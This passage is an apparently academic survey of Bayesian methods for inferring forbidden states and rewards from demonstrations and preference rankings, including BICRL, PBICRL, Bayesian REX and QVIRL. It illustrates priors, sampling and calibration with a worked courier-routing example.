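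Spatially smooth priors apply this kind of link between neighbours. For example, suppose a row of cells leads away from B, none of them is on any route, and each has the same status as the one before it with probability 0.9. The first cell then has a 0.87 chance of being forbidden, the fifth 0.65 and the tenth 0.55. If that probability is 0.99 instead, the tenth cell still has a 0.88 chance. How far a belief about the shortcut spreads depends entirely on the assumed strength of the link. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* uses a Gaussian process, whose kernel encodes the corresponding assumption in continuous spaces.

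A smoothness prior, which favours matching neighbours, also makes the cells next to the demonstrated route probably safe at first, and this can be dangerous. The shortest way around an obstacle runs along its edge, so some of those cells may be forbidden. Correcting the initial belief takes strong evidence that the expert passed up a shortcut.

Shared features link beliefs about B and E more strongly. If both are private roads and the rule is about private roads, one label covers both, and E's probability rises to 0.964, the same as B's. Glazier and colleagues allow this kind of reasoning by estimating how likely a feature value, such as a colour, is to be constrained, regardless of where it occurs. What is inferred from the courier's behaviour then applies to private roads in towns where nobody has recorded any behaviour, but the inference will be wrong if the courier avoided B because of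 a flood.

Uncertainty about how common forbidden cells are creates a weaker link between cells. Suppose the inclusion probability is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each cell then starts with a 50% chance of being forbidden. If route A consists of nine cells, all now known to be permitted, that chance falls to 1 in 11 for any other cell. Adding the evidence that B is probably forbidden raises the probability for E to 0.14. This prior seems to use the data better than a fixed inclusion probability of 0.5 or 0.1. It assumes that the yard is typical of the town, which may be false, since nobody drives through it.

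### Priors that methods actually use

Scobee and Sastry assumed a uniform prior over constraint sets, which is less neutral than it sounds. Exactly half of all possible sets contain any given state, so the prior is the same as including each state with probability 0.5. On their 9-by-9 grid, the expected number of forbidden squares is about 40. Very few maps have that many, yet under this prior the probability of eight or fewer is about 1 in 67 trillion.

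In the courier example, the uniform prior also makes {B, D} slightly more probable than {B}, and adding E to either set doesn't change its probability. A method that reports only the most probable set would forbid the detour based on a 50.7% posterior and would have to choose arbitrarily whether to forbid the yard. With a prior of 0.1, the most probable set is {B} alone, at about 60% with E counted as permitted.

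Some Bayesian methods still use a flat prior. Liu and colleagues describe the starting prior of Papadimitriou and colleagues as uninformative, which for a list of forbidden-or-permitted labels would ordinarily mean flat. Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, infer a label for each feature, forbidden or not, together with a penalty. Their algorithm proposes a change to a label or the penalty and decides whether to accept it using only the likelihood ratio, which amounts to a flat prior over the sets of labels.

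The flat prior probably did little harm in the tests with known features. In the point-mass and robot-arm environments, two of the four features were real constraints, which matches the expected number under an inclusion probability of 0.5. With a hundred features and two real constraints, the prior would fit much worse. A feature that never occurs in a demonstration is like cell E. Changing its label doesn't change the likelihood, so the algorithm accepts every such change and labels the feature "forbidden" in about half of the samples.

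A sparse prior favors sets with few constraints. Subtracting a penalty α from the log-likelihood for each forbidden state gives the same most probable set as prior odds of e^(−α) that each state is forbidden. A penalty of 0 corresponds to a prior probability of 0.5, and a penalty of 2.2 corresponds to 0.1. Liu and colleagues give an objective with a penalty of this form but subtract it from the log of the probability removed by the constraints, so the conversion is not exact. Choosing a penalty also means assuming how many states are forbidden, and the stated probability for a cell like E will be calibrated only if that assumption is true.

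Shah and colleagues assume that each candidate rule that must always hold enters the hypothesis independently and with the same probability. They use a separate probability for the subtasks that must be completed. They also define three structured priors over the order of the subtasks. One puts all the subtasks in a single sequence, another splits them into several independent sequences, and a third arranges them in trees, where a subtask must come before everything below it. They expect suitable restrictions of this kind, based on domain knowledge, to improve inference from few demonstrations.

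The effect of even a carefully chosen inclusion probability depends on how finely the map is divided into cells. Suppose the shortcut consists of ten cells instead of one, each with a prior probability of 0.1 of being forbidden. The chance that at least one is forbidden, which is enough to block the shortcut, is then 65% before we observe any trips, and three trips on A raise it to 98%. Each cell still has only a 15% chance of being forbidden, because a constraint on any one of the ten would explain the courier's behaviour. A planner that treated these ten probabilities as independent would estimate an 80% chance that the shortcut is blocked, rather than 98%. Redrawing the same town on a finer grid without lowering the probability per cell raises the prior probability that each road is blocked.

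*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proves a related result for rewards. It constructs two environments that differ only in how much they discount later rewards, and shows that a prior built for one can favour one policy over another in the second. Similarly, a prior that treats all sets of cells equally can still favour some routes over others, and routes are mostly what matters for a new task.

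No published study seems to have varied the prior probability that a state is forbidden and reported the effect on the posterior for states the demonstrations didn't visit. This is surprising, since the experiment would be easy to run and the courier example suggests the effect would be large. The closest experiment is Scobee and Sastry's test of different stopping thresholds. Changing the threshold changes how readily the search adds constraints, as a prior would, but it doesn't produce probabilities to check.

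*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) reports changing a prior, though over rewards that depend on a task's history rather than constraints. Its early experiments used a uniform prior. The researchers then found it useful to favour simple explanations, in which most transitions earn no reward and leave the task's stage unchanged. The revised prior gives each transition a set probability of having each of these properties, much like an inclusion probability.

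### The same choice without a prior

Methods without an explicit prior still have to handle unvisited states somehow. Zhang and colleagues use synthetic violations that must earn more reward than the expert did, which is the same reasoning as in the courier example. B would count as a violation, but the detour would not, because it earns less than A. The yard would produce no synthetic violation either, so its status would depend on how the neural network extrapolates.

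*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) proposes a more cautious algorithm, SafeQIL, which trains a classifier to estimate the probability that a state belongs to the distribution of demonstrated states and uses that probability as its measure of safety. A state with a probability of 0.3 contributes 30% of its task reward and 70% of a safety penalty. SafeQIL also compares each unfamiliar state with the closest demonstrated one, and lowers the unfamiliar state's estimated long-run value whenever that value exceeds an estimate taken from the demonstration.

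SafeQIL is designed to let an agent recover after straying, so it does not ban unfamiliar states outright. The researchers criticise methods that treat a whole trajectory as unsafe because of one doubtful step. SafeQIL's safety score depends on whether a state resembles the demonstrations, not on whether the demonstrator would have wanted to go there. If B, D and E looked equally unlike route A, they would all get the same score, even though the courier passed up a shortcut in one case and had no reason to visit the other two. SafeQIL has no inclusion probability to lower, so an engineer who thinks most unvisited yards are harmless would have to change the safety penalty or the classifier.

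## Sampling sets of forbidden states with BICRL

With three doubtful cells, the courier example has eight possible constraint sets, few enough to add up by hand. Scobee and Sastry's 9-by-9 grid has 2⁸¹, about 2.4 trillion trillion. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the posterior over constraints has no closed form. Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning, or BICRL, avoids the sum by sampling constraint sets at random, drawing more probable sets more often. Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar presented the idea in *Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop paper from December 2021. The full 2022 paper by Papadimitriou and colleagues added a hierarchical version to reduce the computation.

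### A random walk over constraint sets

BICRL represents a constraint set C with one indicator per state, which is 1 if the state is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted. Its posterior is over pairs (C, λ), where λ is a single penalty that the demonstrator incurs for entering any forbidden state.

The sampling technique is Markov chain Monte Carlo. A Markov chain is a random walk in which the next step depends only on the current position, and Monte Carlo is the general name for calculating by random sampling. The trick is to choose the steps so that, in the long run, the share of time the walk spends at each position equals that position's posterior probability. Metropolis–Hastings is the standard recipe. From the current pair (C, λ) it proposes a changed pair (C′, λ′), and moves there with probability

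min(1, [p(D | C′, λ′) p(C′, λ′)] / [p(D | C, λ) p(C, λ)]).

The general Metropolis-Hastings rule includes a factor that corrects for proposals that are more likely in one direction than the other. Flipping a randomly chosen indicator is equally likely in both directions, so this factor is 1. The term p(D) from Bayes' rule is in both the numerator and denominator of the acceptance ratio and cancels, so the algorithm doesn't have to sum over all possible sets of forbidden states.

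One round of BICRL goes like this:

1. Propose a change, either by flipping the indicator of one state or by shifting λ a little.
2. Run soft value iteration, the backward calculation that McPherson and colleagues used, with the penalty subtracted from the reward: Q(s,a) = r(s,a) − λ × (1 if the move enters a forbidden state) + the average of V(s′), where V(s) is again the log of the sum of exp(Q(s,a)).
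3. Multiply exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)) over all the recorded state-action pairs to get the new likelihood.
4. Accept or reject the proposal by the rule above. After a rejection, the current pair counts as a sample once more.

The 2024 sampler by Papadimitriou and Brown has the same skeleton but a different likelihood.

Liu and colleagues describe two summaries of the resulting samples, the most probable pair and the posterior mean. For each state, the posterior mean is the share of samples in which that state is forbidden. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that the same two summaries are available in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the older method for inferring rewards.

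### One step with the courier

Suppose the penalty is so large that the courier never takes a forbidden road, and we have seen the usual three trips on A. The sampler is at "B forbidden, D and E open", which has a likelihood of 0.9706. It picks one of the three cells at random and proposes to flip it:

| Proposal | Likelihood ratio | Chance of acceptance, prior 0.5 | Chance of acceptance, prior 0.1 |
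|---|---|---|---|
| open B | 0.038 | 3.8% | 34% |
| forbid D | 1.03 | 100% | 11.4% |
| forbid E | 1 | 100% | 11.1% |

Under the flat prior, the sampler rarely accepts a proposal to allow B but always accepts one to forbid it. It therefore stays about 80 rounds at a time in sets that forbid B and about 3 rounds in sets that allow it. B is forbidden in 80/83 of the samples, or 96.4%, which matches the exact answer. The sampler accepts every proposal to allow or forbid E, so E is forbidden in half of the samples. With a prior of 0.1, it still accepts every proposal to allow E but only one in nine to forbid it, so E is forbidden in a tenth of the samples.

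The most probable set is a poor summary of this posterior. Under the flat prior, sets that differ only in cells like E are equally probable. If the town had 40 such cells, about a trillion sets would tie, and one picked at random would forbid about 20 of the 40. An engineer who received only that set couldn't tell that those closures were arbitrary. The posterior mean would be 0.5 for each of the 40 cells, which at least shows the uncertainty.

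The means do not show which states tend to be forbidden together, so a planner that treats the states as independent can misjudge a route, as with the ten-cell shortcut. It is safer to keep the samples and count how many forbid at least one state on a proposed route.

### What a finite penalty buys

Under a strict ban, one recorded violation rules out the true constraint, a problem that *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* left to future work. BICRL avoids this problem because entering a forbidden state multiplies a route's weight by e^(−λ), which may be small but is never zero.

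Suppose we see ten trips, nine on A and one on B, and for simplicity keep A permitted and D open. With a penalty of 3, forbidding B reduces its weight from 2 to about 0.1. The sum of the weights falls from 3.01 to 1.11, and the evidence in favour of a closure is

e^(−3) × (3.01/1.11)^10 ≈ 1,070.

The trip on B divides the odds of a closure by 20, but the smaller sum applies to all ten trips and multiplies the odds by about 21,600 in total. The probability of a closure therefore rises from a prior of 10% to a posterior of 99.2%, whereas the posterior would have been zero under a strict ban.

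The idea comes from constrained optimisation, where people often enforce a limit on violations by subtracting a multiple of their expected number from the reward. Papadimitriou and Brown interpret the multiplier as the average penalty that an agent incurs for a violation. In the likelihood, this penalty only has to describe how the demonstrator treated the rule. An agent that learns from the couriers can still treat B as strictly off limits, and probably should if the rule is there for safety.

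Anyone implementing BICRL from the survey by Liu and colleagues should be careful with its penalty formula, which multiplies λ by the logarithm of an indicator that is 1 for permitted moves and 0 for forbidden ones. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so any positive λ would give a strict ban, and a single violation in the demonstrations would again lead to the inference that the road is permitted.

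The drawback of a finite penalty is that a trip on A no longer proves that A is permitted, as it would under a strict ban. The courier might have been breaking a rule on every trip. If A, B and D are all forbidden, each route loses the same amount and the courier behaves as if none were. With a penalty of 3 and a flat prior on all three roads, the posterior probability that A is forbidden after three trips on it is 4.1%. With a prior of 0.1, it is 0.3%. Both probabilities shrink with more trips but never reach zero.

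Learning λ is also difficult because demonstrations without violations set no upper limit on it. In the ten-trip example, the best-fitting penalty is about 2.9, the value at which the model predicts one violation in ten trips. If there are no violations, however, the likelihood of a set that forbids B keeps rising towards its strict-ban value as λ grows. Under a flat prior over all positive penalties, the sampler would then drift towards ever larger values of λ. The prior therefore has to limit λ, for example with an upper bound.

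With a penalty as small as 0.1, three trips on A multiply the odds that B is forbidden by only 1.2, because the penalty would barely discourage the courier from entering a forbidden road. The probability BICRL assigns to B being forbidden therefore depends partly on which penalties the prior allows.

BICRL also uses one penalty for every forbidden state. Papadimitriou and Brown note that earlier methods, including BICRL, cannot infer constraints of different severity, and give the example of a car that has to avoid both pedestrians and tree branches. If couriers often cut through a private road but never through a school playground, a shared λ must fall between the penalties that would suit each place.

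### Random outcomes and incomplete records

Papadimitriou and colleagues say that BICRL can handle stochastic environments. Suppose the demonstrator receives a penalty of 3 for landing in a forbidden square. A move with a 10% chance of sliding into one then has an expected penalty of 0.3, and the model predicts the move 74% as often as an otherwise equally good one without the risk. The thresholds of McPherson and colleagues are all-or-nothing. With a threshold of 25%, the same risk would not affect the demonstrator's choice, and with a threshold of 5%, the demonstrator would never make the move.

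BICRL's other advantage is that it can learn from partial trajectories and even from unconnected state-action pairs, because it multiplies the probabilities of single choices. Scobee and Sastry's likelihood needs whole trajectories, because it divides the weight of a complete route by a sum over complete routes. If a camera at the depot gate records one turn towards A, that observation triples the odds that B is forbidden. A recording of the whole trip would also triple them, since the rest of the trip involves no choice.

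A sighting from a camera halfway along A doesn't change the posterior, because the courier there has only one way to go and carries on with probability 1 whichever cells are forbidden. The sighting is still evidence, since a courier on A did not take B, but the product of single choices leaves out how likely the courier was to be at that spot. So BICRL can use fragments, but only those that include a decision affect the posterior much, and a large archive of fragments from the middle of roads could leave it equal to the prior.

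### How long the walk has to be

The posterior means are estimates, and for undemonstrated states their sampling error can be mistaken for information. On a grid of 100 states, the sampler proposes flipping each state about once every 100 rounds. If a state, like E, has no effect on the likelihood, its exact posterior under the flat prior is 0.5, but after 1,000 rounds the estimate has a standard error of 0.16. Sampling error alone will therefore give some such states estimates of 0.3 and others 0.7. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes about 62,000 rounds.

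With a prior of 0.1, a short run can be dangerous. If every state starts out permitted, the sampler forbids a given state like E in only about one round in 900. After 1,000 rounds, it has never forbidden about a third of these states, so its estimate of the posterior mean for each of them is exactly zero. An agent would treat them as proven safe when the correct probability that each is forbidden is 10%.

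Each of those rounds requires a new pass of value iteration over the whole grid. McPherson and colleagues' greedy search scores all the candidates in a single backward pass, so it might find five constraints in a handful of passes, while BICRL uses tens of thousands. Papadimitriou's Berkeley thesis, *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning*, follows BICRL with a preference-based method, and the first advantage it lists for that method is that it does not calculate a new policy at each iteration.

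More rounds may still not be enough if the posterior has several explanations that are far apart. Suppose the shortcut crosses an island by two bridges, one after the other. Each bridge is five cells wide, so closing one takes five forbidden cells. The courier has made 20 trips on A, and the prior is 0.1 per cell. Closing the first bridge and closing the second explain the trips equally well, so each should get about half the probability.

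The sampler flips one cell at a time, so it can hardly move from one explanation to the other. It can close the second bridge while the first stays closed, but each extra closed cell divides the prior probability by 9 without raising the likelihood. The set with both bridges closed is therefore 59,049 times less probable than either explanation alone. If the sampler instead starts by opening the first bridge, and one open lane is enough to restore the shortcut, the 20 trips become about 3 billion times less likely.

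A run that starts with the first bridge closed would probably keep it closed, and would estimate the probability that each cell of the second bridge is forbidden at about 10%, when the correct figure is about 55%. An agent that starts its next task on the island would then treat the first bridge as forbidden and the second as fairly safe, and nothing in the output would indicate the error.

The usual check is to start several runs from different constraint sets and compare their means. If the means disagree about the bridges, the samples do not yet represent the posterior. Agreement is weaker evidence that they do, because all the runs may have settled on the same explanation and missed others. Proposals that move a whole block of forbidden cells at once would help, but someone has to guess which blocks to move.

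A flat prior removes the barrier, because forbidding another unvisited cell never lowers the prior probability or the likelihood. The sampler can then pass freely through sets that close both bridges. This prior is the easiest to sample with, but it is also one of the least plausible, because it implies that half of all states are forbidden on average.

### Splitting the map

Hierarchical BICRL infers constraints locally, in parts of the state space, and then combines the local estimates into a global one. Papadimitriou and colleagues report that this is accurate and computationally efficient. As a rough example, suppose a grid of 100 states is divided into four blocks of 25, and the computation value iteration needs is proportional to the number of states. Each round then takes a quarter of the computation, and each block needs only a quarter as many rounds to give every state the same number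 of flips. The four blocks together take a quarter of the original computation, and ten blocks would take a tenth.

Dividing the map also cuts the trajectories into pieces, which BICRL can use because it doesn't need complete ones. But a poorly placed boundary can discard evidence. The evidence about B comes entirely from the courier's choice between A and B at the depot. If A and B fell in different blocks, and the algorithm analysed each block without that choice, B's block would contain no demonstrations and the posterior for B would equal its prior. A division also hides any link between states on opposite sides of a boundary, such as the two bridges. A sensible division would follow the structure of the task and keep each route taken in the same block as its alternatives.

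Splitting does not help with continuous states. Liu and colleagues say that sampling constraint sets from a continuous space is computationally intractable, and that extending BICRL to such spaces remains an open problem. The space could be divided into cells, but a robot arm with six joints and ten positions per joint has a million cells. At one flip per round, it would take a million rounds to propose a change to each cell once on average. Using indicators for a few features instead of every state would make the problem much smaller, if someone knows which features matter.

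### Counting the evidence once

According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, BICRL uses the posterior from each run as the prior for the next. This is ordinary Bayesian updating if each run uses new demonstrations. But their formula has the same demonstrations in every run. Taken literally, it would count the same evidence again each time, which would invalidate the posterior.

For the courier, with a prior of 0.1, the first run gives B a probability of 74.7%. A second run on the same three trips would raise it to 98.7%, and a third would raise it to 99.95%, the same as if the courier had made nine trips. E would stay at 10% throughout. The overconfidence would therefore be greatest for states about which the demonstrations contained evidence.

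A literal reading of the survey's formula is probably wrong, because the sampler that Papadimitriou and Brown published in 2024 never turns a posterior into a new prior. Each candidate starts from the previous sample, and the algorithm compares their likelihoods on the full data. The formula looks like a loose description of this process.

### Accurate estimates and honest probabilities

Papadimitriou and colleagues report that BICRL infers constraints more accurately than earlier approaches and therefore produces safer policies. Their abstract makes no claim about calibration, which accuracy does not guarantee. If 10 of 100 states are forbidden, a method that gives those ten a 0.6 probability of being forbidden and the rest 0.4 labels every state correctly at a cutoff of 0.5. But its probabilities are badly calibrated, since none of the states it rates at 0.4 is forbidden. Conversely, a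 method that gives all 100 states a probability of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated but cannot identify which states are forbidden.

The abstract also suggests using the posterior for active learning, in which the agent asks about the states it is least sure of. This is a sound use of a posterior, but what the agent asks depends on the prior. With a prior of 0.5, the courier's yard is the most uncertain cell and B, at 96.4%, is the least. With a prior of 0.1, B is the most uncertain, at 74.7%, and the yard, at 10%, is the least. An agent with the second prior would ask about the road it already has evidence about, and might never ask about the yard.

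If the prior inclusion probability, the courier's rationality and the range of penalties are all correct, a long enough run gives calibrated probabilities for every state, including undemonstrated ones. If the prior is wrong, more computation does not help with states like E. For example, in a town where 5% of yards are forbidden, BICRL with a flat prior will give each unvisited yard a probability that approaches 50% with more rounds.

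## Preference rankings and methods borrowed from Bayesian reward inference

BICRL is slow because it has to plan again for every constraint set the sampler proposes. Researchers working on reward inference faced the same problem years earlier, and constraint inference has since borrowed one of their solutions. This method scores each hypothesis by how well it explains a person's ranking of good and bad trajectories, which requires no planning. Rankings can also provide evidence about states that a careful demonstrator never enters.

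### A posterior over rewards

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir proposed inferring a probability distribution over the rewards a demonstrator might be pursuing. Under a candidate reward R, the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(αQ*(s,a)). Q*(s,a) is the total discounted reward from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and α measures the demonstrator's rationality, as β did for the courier. Multiplying these probabilities over the observed actions gives the likelihood.

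Any change to R changes Q*, and computing Q* requires planning. The PolicyWalk sampler moves through a grid of possible reward values in small steps and stores the best policy for the current reward. After each step, it checks whether that policy is still the best and replans only if it is not. A small change in reward usually changes the best policy only slightly, so a few rounds of planning from the old policy are enough. This shortcut would help less with constraints, because closing one square on a narrow bridge can force a long detour.

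Ramachandran and Amir also prove that, under a uniform prior, the number of steps PolicyWalk needs grows only with the square of the number of states. But they assume rewards so small that the likelihood varies by at most a constant factor, so the result has little bearing on very informative demonstrations, such as the courier's 20 trips that avoided the island with two bridges.

They also show that the policy with the lowest expected loss under the posterior is the one that is optimal for the average reward, so an agent can average the samples and plan once. Suppose a yard has a 10% chance of being forbidden, with a penalty of 50. The agent then plans as if entering the yard carried a penalty of 5, and crosses it if going around would reduce its reward by more than that. If the ban is strict, the penalty is infinite and so is the average, so the agent would avoid every cell with any chance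 of being forbidden. Averaging is therefore useful for constraints only if someone first sets a finite penalty for violations.

### Ranking trajectories instead of replanning

PolicyWalk is practical in small worlds, but in a video game a single round of planning can take hours. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, avoided planning with a method called Bayesian REX. It takes a set of trajectories and a list of preferences between them. If someone prefers trajectory i to trajectory j, the likelihood of that preference is

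P(τᵢ ≻ τⱼ) = exp(βR(τᵢ)) / [exp(βR(τᵢ)) + exp(βR(τⱼ))].

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of pairwise choice. It has the same form as the courier's choice between two roads, but the options are now two recordings. The sum in the denominator therefore has only two terms, and computing it doesn't require working out what else the demonstrator could have done.

The method also computes R(τ) quickly. A neural network first learns to summarise each game screen as 64 numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The method adds up each trajectory's features once and stores the totals, so scoring a new set of weights on 12 trajectories takes 768 multiplications, plus the comparisons. With 66 preferences, Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. Standard Bayesian reward inference would have needed more than ten hours of GPU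 training per sample.

Rankings work best when the trajectories vary in quality. On random 6-by-6 grids, Bayesian REX learned from 20 ranked random walks about as well as the older method did from 20 optimal demonstrations. Its policies fell short of the best possible reward by 0.006, and the older method's by 0.009. When Bayesian REX received 30 optimal demonstrations, with random walks automatically labelled as worse, its shortfall was 0.034, compared with 0.006 for the older method.

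The researchers then used the posterior to look for policies that earn a high predicted reward without playing the game properly. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, a policy that never pressed a button had a higher average predicted reward than four policies that did play, because it survived a long time. But its 5th percentile across the sampled rewards was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for the best of the four. The predicted rewards varied widely across samples for this kind of behaviour, which the demonstrations did not include.

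In Seaquest, a submarine game, the same check failed. The idle policy scored no points, but the average and 5th percentile of its predicted returns were both high because nearly all the sampled rewards favoured it. Adding one ranked demonstration of idling fixed this. Agreement among samples therefore does not show that unfamiliar behaviour is safe, although disagreement is a useful warning. Brown and colleagues say that their bounds depend on good features, accurate preferences and a sampler that has run long enough.

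### Constraints of different severity

Daniel Brown is also an author of the method that brought this idea to constraints, Preference-Based Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning, or PBICRL. Papadimitriou and Brown start from a known nominal reward and a list of features, such as "inside the orange region". Each feature has an indicator c, which is 1 if the feature is a constraint, and its own penalty weight w. The reward in state s is

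r(s) = nominal reward + the sum over features of c × w × the feature's value in s.

Separate weights remove BICRL's restriction to one penalty for every forbidden state.

A person sorts the trajectories into groups from best to worst, which is easier than comparing every pair. PBICRL then compares every trajectory with every trajectory in a worse group. For τᵢ in the better group k and τⱼ in the worse group ℓ, the likelihood is

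P(τᵢ ≻ τⱼ) = exp(βr̄ᵢ − m) / [exp(βr̄ᵢ − m) + exp(βr̄ⱼ)],

where r̄ is a trajectory's average reward per step and m is a margin set for that pair of groups. The full likelihood multiplies these terms over all the pairs.

The margin is there because the order of the groups does not show how far apart they are. With β = 1 and no margin, a gap of 3 in average reward already gives a ranking a probability of 95%, so a larger penalty would hardly improve the fit. With a margin of 2.9, the same gap gives only 52% and reaching 95% takes a gap of 5.9, so the sampler moves towards larger penalties.

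The size of a penalty therefore depends partly on assumptions. If every trajectory in the worst group crosses a red region and no other trajectory does, the likelihood sets no upper limit on the red penalty, just as demonstrations without violations set no upper limit on the penalty in BICRL. The published sampler has no prior to limit the penalty either, so the estimate will depend on the margin, and perhaps on how long the sampler runs.

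Papadimitriou and Brown choose the margins by asking the person for a rough ratio, such as "the second gap is four times the first". They run the inference with several candidate margins and keep the ones whose inferred rewards come closest to that ratio. The resulting posterior doesn't account for uncertainty in these margins, although the person's ratio was only approximate.

Averaging the reward over a trajectory also has a drawback, because a single violation counts for less in a longer trajectory. One step in a region with a penalty of 100 lowers the average by 1 in a trajectory of 100 steps, but by only 0.2 in one of 500. In the longer case, the model gives a person only a 55% chance of preferring an otherwise identical trajectory without the violation, even though most people would notice a collision however long the drive was.

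PBICRL's sampler resembles BICRL's. In the experiments with known features, three out of four proposals flip an indicator and the fourth shifts a penalty by a small random amount. PBICRL returns only the most probable combination of indicators and penalties. Ramachandran and Amir had already called this kind of estimate less representative than the mean when a posterior has several peaks.

Even the full set of samples would probably show too little uncertainty. With 60 trajectories in each of three groups, the likelihood treats 10,800 comparisons as independent, although the person made only 180 sorting decisions. It counts each decision many times, so one trajectory in the wrong group affects 120 comparisons. Rerunning BICRL on the same three deliveries would reuse evidence in much the same way.

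### How well PBICRL found the constraints

In the first test, a point moves across a plane towards a goal, past an orange region with a penalty of 10 and a red one with a penalty of 100. Each of the three groups contained 60 trajectories. The baseline, a version of Bayesian REX that was given the nominal reward but had no indicators, wrongly changed the weights of features that were not constraints. PBICRL identified the two real constraints even without margins, but it needed margins to show how much worse the red region was than the orange one.

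A simulated robot arm had a similar pair of regions, with penalties of 20 and 100. Papadimitriou and Brown's project page shows safer runs with PBICRL's weights than with the baseline's, but gives no constraint violation rate.

The other tests used the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Ant, with a penalty beyond a certain distance from the start. PBICRL knew that the constraint was a single boundary and had to find its position. The comparison was with the method from *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, and the results are averages over five runs:

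| | HalfCheetah, boundary at 8 | Ant, boundary at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, soft-constraint method | 69.74 | 103.37 |
| Squared error, PBICRL | 0.073 | 0.20 |
| Running time, soft-constraint method | 20,650 seconds | 22,703 seconds |
| Running time, PBICRL | 3,298 seconds | 3,165 seconds |

The soft-constraint method placed the boundary near the robots' starting positions, while PBICRL typically placed it within half a unit of its true position. However, PBICRL learned from 100 good and 100 bad trajectories, while the soft-constraint method learned from 200 good ones, some of which broke the constraint. Labelled violations show roughly where a boundary lies, so the labels, rather than the Bayesian method, may account for much of the improvement. Papadimitriou and Brown did not compare PBICRL with BICRL.

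With only 20 trajectories per group, the squared error on HalfCheetah averaged 50.68, with a standard deviation of 98.68. Those figures would be consistent with four good runs and one that missed the boundary by about 16 units. A useful posterior would have been wide in the bad run, so an engineer could see that the estimate was unreliable, but the paper reports only the error of the single best estimate and does not test calibration.

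More recent work supports the concern about penalty sizes. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that the plain Bradley–Terry model can rank trajectories correctly and still underestimate their average cost. One collision often leads to others, so a few trajectories have very high costs, which a model trained on rankings tends to miss. In their tests, agents trained with the plain model exceeded the true cost limit in five of six robot tasks, including one where the cost was 50.8 against a limit of 40.

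Li and colleagues' remedy is a "dead zone", which subtracts a constant when scoring trajectories labelled unsafe, just as PBICRL subtracts a margin. With the dead zone, average costs stayed below the limit in all six tasks. Doubling the constant from its best value made the agent too cautious. Li and colleagues learn a single cost function rather than a posterior, and they assume that people's labels contain no mistakes.

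### What a ranking can reveal about the yard

A ranking can directly raise or lower the probability that yard E was forbidden, whereas the courier's deliveries could change it only through an assumed link between yard E and some other place.

Suppose a dispatcher compares two simulated trips that have the same reward before any penalty and differ only in whether they pass through the yard. With a penalty of 3 and no margin, the dispatcher prefers the trip that avoids the yard 95% of the time if the yard is forbidden, and half the time if it is permitted. With a prior inclusion probability of 10%, one ranking against the yard raises the probability to 17%, and five independent ones raise it to 74%. A single ranking in favour of the yard instead lowers it from 10% to 1%.

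How much a ranking reveals about a constraint depends on which trips are compared. If the dispatcher ranks a trip on detour D below one on route A, the probability that D is forbidden stays at about 10%, because D is so slow that it would rank lower even if it were open. Comparing D with an equally slow road known to be open would be as informative as the comparison for the yard.

Someone still has to produce a trajectory that enters the yard. If no ranked trajectory does, and no feature links the yard to places that appear in the rankings, the posterior for the yard equals the prior, as in BICRL. Bad trajectories are easy to generate in simulation but can be dangerous to collect on a real robot.

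*Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024) needs neither bad demonstrations nor human labels. It trains a policy to earn high reward and treats the policy's trajectories as an unlabelled mixture of permitted and forbidden states. However, a high-reward policy, like the demonstrator, is unlikely to visit states far from a rewarding route.

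Rankings also reflect things people care about besides safety. PBICRL separates these from safety by assuming that the nominal reward is known, so if a dispatcher dislikes the yard because it is ugly, their rankings will make it look forbidden. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) criticises the need to separate task and safety objectives in advance, and instead uses preferences that reflect an unknown mixture of objectives.

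### Approximating values instead of sampling rewards

Rankings are not the only way to avoid repeated planning. Computing Q* from a reward is expensive, but computing the reward from Q* takes one step:

R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ × the average over next states s′ of the largest Q*(s′,a′).

ValueWalk, the sampler in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), samples values of Q* instead of rewards. It still has trouble with large problems because it has to sample many quantities.

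*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (QVIRL; Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, August 2026) replaced the sampling with variational inference, which adjusts the parameters of a simple distribution, here a Gaussian, until it approximates the posterior. For each state and action, a neural network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for Q*, along with a short code that determines how strongly the values of different state-action pairs are correlated. The largest of several Gaussian values is not itself Gaussian, so QVIRL approximates it with a Gaussian to obtain a posterior over rewards.

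QVIRL scales much further than PolicyWalk. It learned to land a simulated spacecraft described by 8 numbers and to drive on a highway described by 25. It also learned two Atari games from stacks of four 84-by-84 images, or 28,224 pixel values. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 of a strong method that gives no posterior.

Bajgar and colleagues also tested calibration on 100 random 8-by-8 grids. The true reward fell inside QVIRL's 90% intervals in 90.1% of states, compared with 52.1% for the variational method from *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Five demonstrations of five steps each can visit at most 25 of the 64 states, so most of these intervals were for states that no demonstration visited.

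This result is encouraging, but the researchers drew the true rewards from the same distribution they gave QVIRL as its prior. Intervals taken from the prior, without any demonstrations, would also have contained the truth about 90% of the time. The test shows that QVIRL's approximations don't spoil a correct prior, whereas those of the 2021 method did. It leaves open what happens in unvisited states when the prior is wrong.

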